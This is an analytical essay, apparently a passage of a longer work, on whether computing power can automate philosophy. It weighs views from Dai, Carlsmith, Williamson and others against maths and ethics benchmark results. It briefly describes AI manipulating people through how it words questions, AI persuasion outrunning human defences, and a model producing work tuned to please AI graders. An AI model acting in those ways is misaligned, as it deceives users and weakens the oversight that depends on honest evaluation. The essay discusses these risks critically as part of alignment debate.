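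More computing power doesn't solve the shortage of good philosophy to train on or the difficulty of recognizing it, though more data might partly solve the shortage. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai 2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators then often drew with four or six fingers, or two thumbs. Good pictures of hands made up a small part of the training data, as good philosophy does. But anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, and developers can always photograph more hands. Dai expected the trouble with hands to be temporary for these reasons, and hands did get much better. Philosophy has neither advantage, because good philosophy is hard to recognize and developers can't easily produce more of it.

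One commenter on that post asked why philosophical competence wouldn't come by default, through training on the existing literature and human evaluation. If it didn't, the commenter argued, people would easily notice and wouldn't hand power to AI systems they knew were incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that people might not notice, because AI systems may become very good at persuasion before people can defend themselves against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. Dai also worries that people may use new technology to lock in their present values before philosophy catches up, whereas a bad economic policy can probably be reversed.

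Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "no training data". Good examples might exist but be hard to collect, in which case philosophers could gather them. Or our idea of good philosophy might not be clear enough for us to recognise good examples. Dai gives some credence to both. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, call on philosophers to help build AI for their field, because they think it could change philosophy as much as writing did. Their help would matter most if the examples exist.

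### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians have the feedback that philosophers lack, so recent results in mathematics show what computing can do when answers are checkable. OpenAI's October results covered 372 of about 4,000 problems, roughly one in eleven, in 722 manuscripts. OpenAI used such problems because the model had outgrown its existing mathematics tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists the Unique Games Conjecture and the free group factor problem, a question in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

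If the three hours of computing behind an average result ran on ten H100 chips, the model used at most about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. With that many operations, Gödel's search through all possible proofs, checking one string per operation, would have covered proofs of up to 66 symbols in a two-symbol alphabet, which is about eight typed characters.

So a search can be hopeless as theorists first describe it but take little computing in another form. Training has taught the model which steps are likely to lead to a proof, so it doesn't try strings in order. Levin similarly suspected that mathematicians think in a language where useful ideas are short. The computing used in training counts toward the total needed for discovery, but after training, the model needs little computing to find each proof. None of this contradicts the theorems about worst cases.

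At three hours each, all 4,000 problems would take 12,000 hours, or one day if 500 ran at once. Anyone with that much computing could have the same model write 4,000 philosophy papers instead. Perhaps 372 would be right, but readers would have no reliable way to find them, and 4,000 confidently written papers that contradict one another would be of little use.

Mathematicians can sort good results from bad even when a computer hasn't checked them. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised another fourteen, in some cases to repair a proof. People found these mistakes within days because mathematicians agree about what counts as a mistake.

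Formal proofs also ease what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they build on, so they have tended to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Philosophers have the same problem, but they don't have formal proofs to ease it.

Lean also avoids the problem of judges who share mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel does all the checking. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A language model and Lean also work so differently that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A panel of language models that grades philosophy papers has neither advantage.

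### When the proof is right but the question is in doubt

Even in mathematics, a computer checks only that a theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether the theorem answers their question. In September OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, and a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

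A similar dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underpins modern particle physics. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists in a precise sense and has a property called a mass gap. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes this kind of proof, known as weak existence, unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. The proof-checking software Lean can settle whether the proof is valid, but whether it proves what the prize asks for depends on what "exists" was supposed to mean.

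Mathematicians can settle disputes about whether a formal statement captures the original question fairly quickly, because the question was already written in precise terms. In philosophy, that dispute is often the whole problem. Someone could formalise "free will" and use the proof assistant Lean to confirm that it is compatible with determinism, but philosophers would still argue about whether the definition was right. The proof would take little computing power, and more computing power wouldn't help them choose the definition.

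### Carlsmith on capability and disposition

Joseph Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, thinks AIs will probably gain philosophical ability without special effort. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats philosophy as a way of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith calls philosophy "human-like" if humans would endorse it on reflection. He uses that term because some concepts, such as our moral ones, may have no objectively correct way to be extended. Two value systems might disagree about whether we may use pigs in medical experiments, and so might two reasonable ways of developing the same one. Even if neither way is objectively correct, we may care a great deal which one an AI uses.

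Carlsmith separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligent AI facing a question about manipulation would know how humans would extend their ethics to it, but might not care. Carlsmith therefore expects disposition to be the main challenge.

Manipulation is his leading example. Suppose an AI is about to ask a person whether some way of influencing them is acceptable. It can predict that they will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another. Asking can't settle the matter, because the choice of wording may itself be manipulative. More computing power makes the problem worse, because the AI can predict the person's reaction to each wording more accurately.

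Carlsmith also sees getting feedback as a difficulty. He compares philosophy with other work that is hard to test, such as forecasting. Nobody can check a prediction about the next decade yet, but we can practise on shorter forecasts and see how they turn out. Ethics has no such outcomes to check against. We can observe that opinions have changed or converged, but this doesn't establish that the new opinions are right.

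Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, having the best human judges evaluate AI arguments, and using AI to help people judge arguments they couldn't assess alone. He also wants researchers to let AI systems reflect in a controlled setting and study where they end up. Computing power would help with this last suggestion. Researchers could run the same reflection a thousand times, with the arguments in a different order each time, and see whether the conclusions depend on the order, as they did in the small example of reflective equilibrium about hurting animals. If they did, we would know not to trust any one run, but if they didn't, we would know only that the method was stable.

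Dai's reply, in the comments, is that Carlsmith doesn't emphasise the difficulties enough. Dai makes five related points.

- Humans are slow and expensive judges, and it is far from clear that existing or foreseeable methods can do without them or find a firmer standard.
- Human judgements don't seem safe as a target for an AI that is better than humans at finding whatever pleases them.
- Methods for helping people oversee stronger AI look underwhelming so far and face special difficulties in philosophy.
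- An AI might seem philosophically competent and still have failed to learn something important.
- Much human philosophy must be wrong, since people disagree so much. We would have to choose between imposing one tradition on everybody and copying the whole range of traditions, mistakes included, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

Carlsmith and Dai mainly disagree about what sort of AI to expect. Carlsmith's argument that capability comes by default applies to AI systems that are better than humans at everything, which by definition includes philosophy. Dai worries about systems that are better than humans at most things but worse at philosophy, and thinks that by the time we had them it might be too late to pause. Dai later noted that a pause might still be possible if the systems realised they were bad at philosophy and saw why this called for one, but expects them to lack that insight by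 default as well.

Carlsmith could answer that we don't need finished philosophy to get through the next few years. We can recognise obviously dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, without sophisticated philosophy. Carlsmith would first build systems that avoid such behaviour, then use them to work on the subtler questions. Carlsmith admits that manipulation is an awkward exception, since people will be exposed to it while they use those systems. Dai's worry about timing seems right at least for manipulation.

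### Philosophy as one science among others

Timothy Williamson's account of philosophy, as *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* presents it, is the one most likely to make computing power the main limit. Williamson considers philosophy a non-natural science, like mathematics, and thinks theoretical physics may be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy grows through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through disconnected leaps by visionaries.

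Large numbers of AI systems could supply small contributions. If each mind needs $10^{15}$ operations a second, the world's AI chips could run about 40 million minds at once. If philosophy advances like other sciences, much of its progress could come from assigning enough of these minds to enough subproblems.

Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods should work equally well for science and philosophy, because the methods people use in the two fields look so different. A commenter under the post thought that philosophy's distinctive trait is "the ease of getting stuck in wrong answers", since contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and there is no feedback from reality. If so, even forty million philosophers could all get stuck in the same wrong answers.

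But Williamson fairly points out that feedback is also scarce in parts of science. Theoretical physicists have worked for decades on ideas that no experiment can yet test, and like philosophers, they judge those ideas partly by simplicity and fit with what is already known. If AI systems do well at that kind of physics, it would be some evidence that they can manage without quick feedback. It would be weaker evidence about ethics, since physicists learned to value simplicity from theories that experiments had tested.

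### Learning from questions that can be checked

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if the systems fell short of the right answers, the blogger thinks they would probably get closer than humans.

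One reason for optimism is that AI could make progress faster in philosophy than in sciences that need experiments. Philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that it proceeds by thought and not by observation. An AI system working on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has predicted your choice, doesn't have to wait for a laboratory. This seems right about the pace of work, but scientists also use experiments to find out when they are wrong, and philosophers don't get that correction because their work is a priori.

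Another argument is that evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for philosophy, yet humans know things they can't verify. The essay's examples include that the universe is billions of years old and was not created five minutes ago with the appearance of age, and that logical positivism (the view that only statements we can verify or prove from definitions are meaningful) is false. So pressure to be good at practical tasks has produced some philosophical ability in humans, and training might do the same for AI.

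Human philosophers never had much feedback either, which is a strong reply to the view that philosophy needs it. But this reply supports only as much competence as humans have. As Bentham's Bulldog concedes, better reasoning might make an AI's beliefs more consistent without correcting wrong starting points. The best examples of philosophical knowledge are also claims that most philosophers now accept, but the essay includes the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, and many philosophers reject the answer it gives.

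### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a proposal by Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train superintelligent AI systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions, while another might give more weight to simplicity. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about philosophy.

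Computing power would be useful here because the tests can be as large as the budget allows. If one constitution is right 90% of the time and another 91%, each must answer about 13,500 questions for a good chance of telling them apart. A computer can handle that many questions more easily than human examiners can.

Adding more questions will not separate two constitutions that differ only in how they treat philosophy. Suppose both reason identically about mathematics and forecasts, but one trusts intuitions about particular moral cases while the other trusts general principles. They would get the same score but disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. Bentham's Bulldog raises the related worry that good reasoning about morality may not be enough without the right initial intuitions. The plan can therefore rule out bad habits of reasoning that also appear outside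 philosophy, such as overconfidence, but it could leave the hardest choices open.

The essay also proposes an escalating ladder, in which human philosophers would grade AI systems until the systems surpass them, and those systems would then grade the next generation. This could work because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The graders would assess how well the arguments are made, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. If several ladders reached the same answers, that would be some evidence for those answers.

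The ladder works only if good judgement is passed on through many generations. If each generation preserved 95% of what made the previous one's judgement good, only 36% would remain after twenty generations. In a podcast from Forethought, Fin Moorhouse is sceptical that AI systems can evaluate themselves recursively as well as they would need to. The mathematicians' version of the ladder avoids this problem because Lean applies the same standard to every generation.

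### Tests on philosophical questions

Researchers can give models definite scores on philosophy only by choosing questions that have agreed answers, or by scoring something other than correctness. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, is an early example, and the models it covered are now obsolete. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds \$1,000. A predictor has put \$1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get \$990,000 on average and people who take both get \$11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't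 change what is already in the closed box.

The researchers scored models on many questions with right answers about what each decision theory recommends. Which theory to follow is disputed, so for that question they only recorded the models' attitudes. Models that scored higher tended to lean towards evidential decision theory. This could be because more capable models see that the theory is correct, or because they have absorbed the opinions of people who write about these puzzles online, and we can't determine which from the scores.

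*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models reason about moral problems, using 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts for what a good response should include or avoid. Neither a model's size nor its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well it did. That counts somewhat against Williamson's view, on which skill in the other sciences should carry over to philosophy, and against the idea that larger models will become good at ethics without special effort. The evidence is limited, though, because covering the considerations that experts list is a different skill from finding the right answer.

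Asking readers for their opinion has a different weakness, because a model trained on their ratings would learn to sound wise to newspaper readers. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues showed 900 Americans advice on dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Bentham's Bulldog has a more cautious impression of current models, that their answers are better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of PhD students.

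### Judgement outside philosophy

Evidence from office work suggests that judgement improves less predictably than skill at tasks a computer can grade. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led their October round, both averaging 65%.

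Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved a lot in a short time while OpenAI's didn't improve. So judgement isn't out of reach for AI, but a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, likewise describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and finds it very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly.

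On research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which are weaknesses in what Dai calls proposing. They were also weak at evaluating, as they struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff could spot that preference because they could recognise the better work. If developers used such a model as a grader on a philosophical ladder, it would reward the next generation for resembling itself, and the developers might have no better work for comparison.
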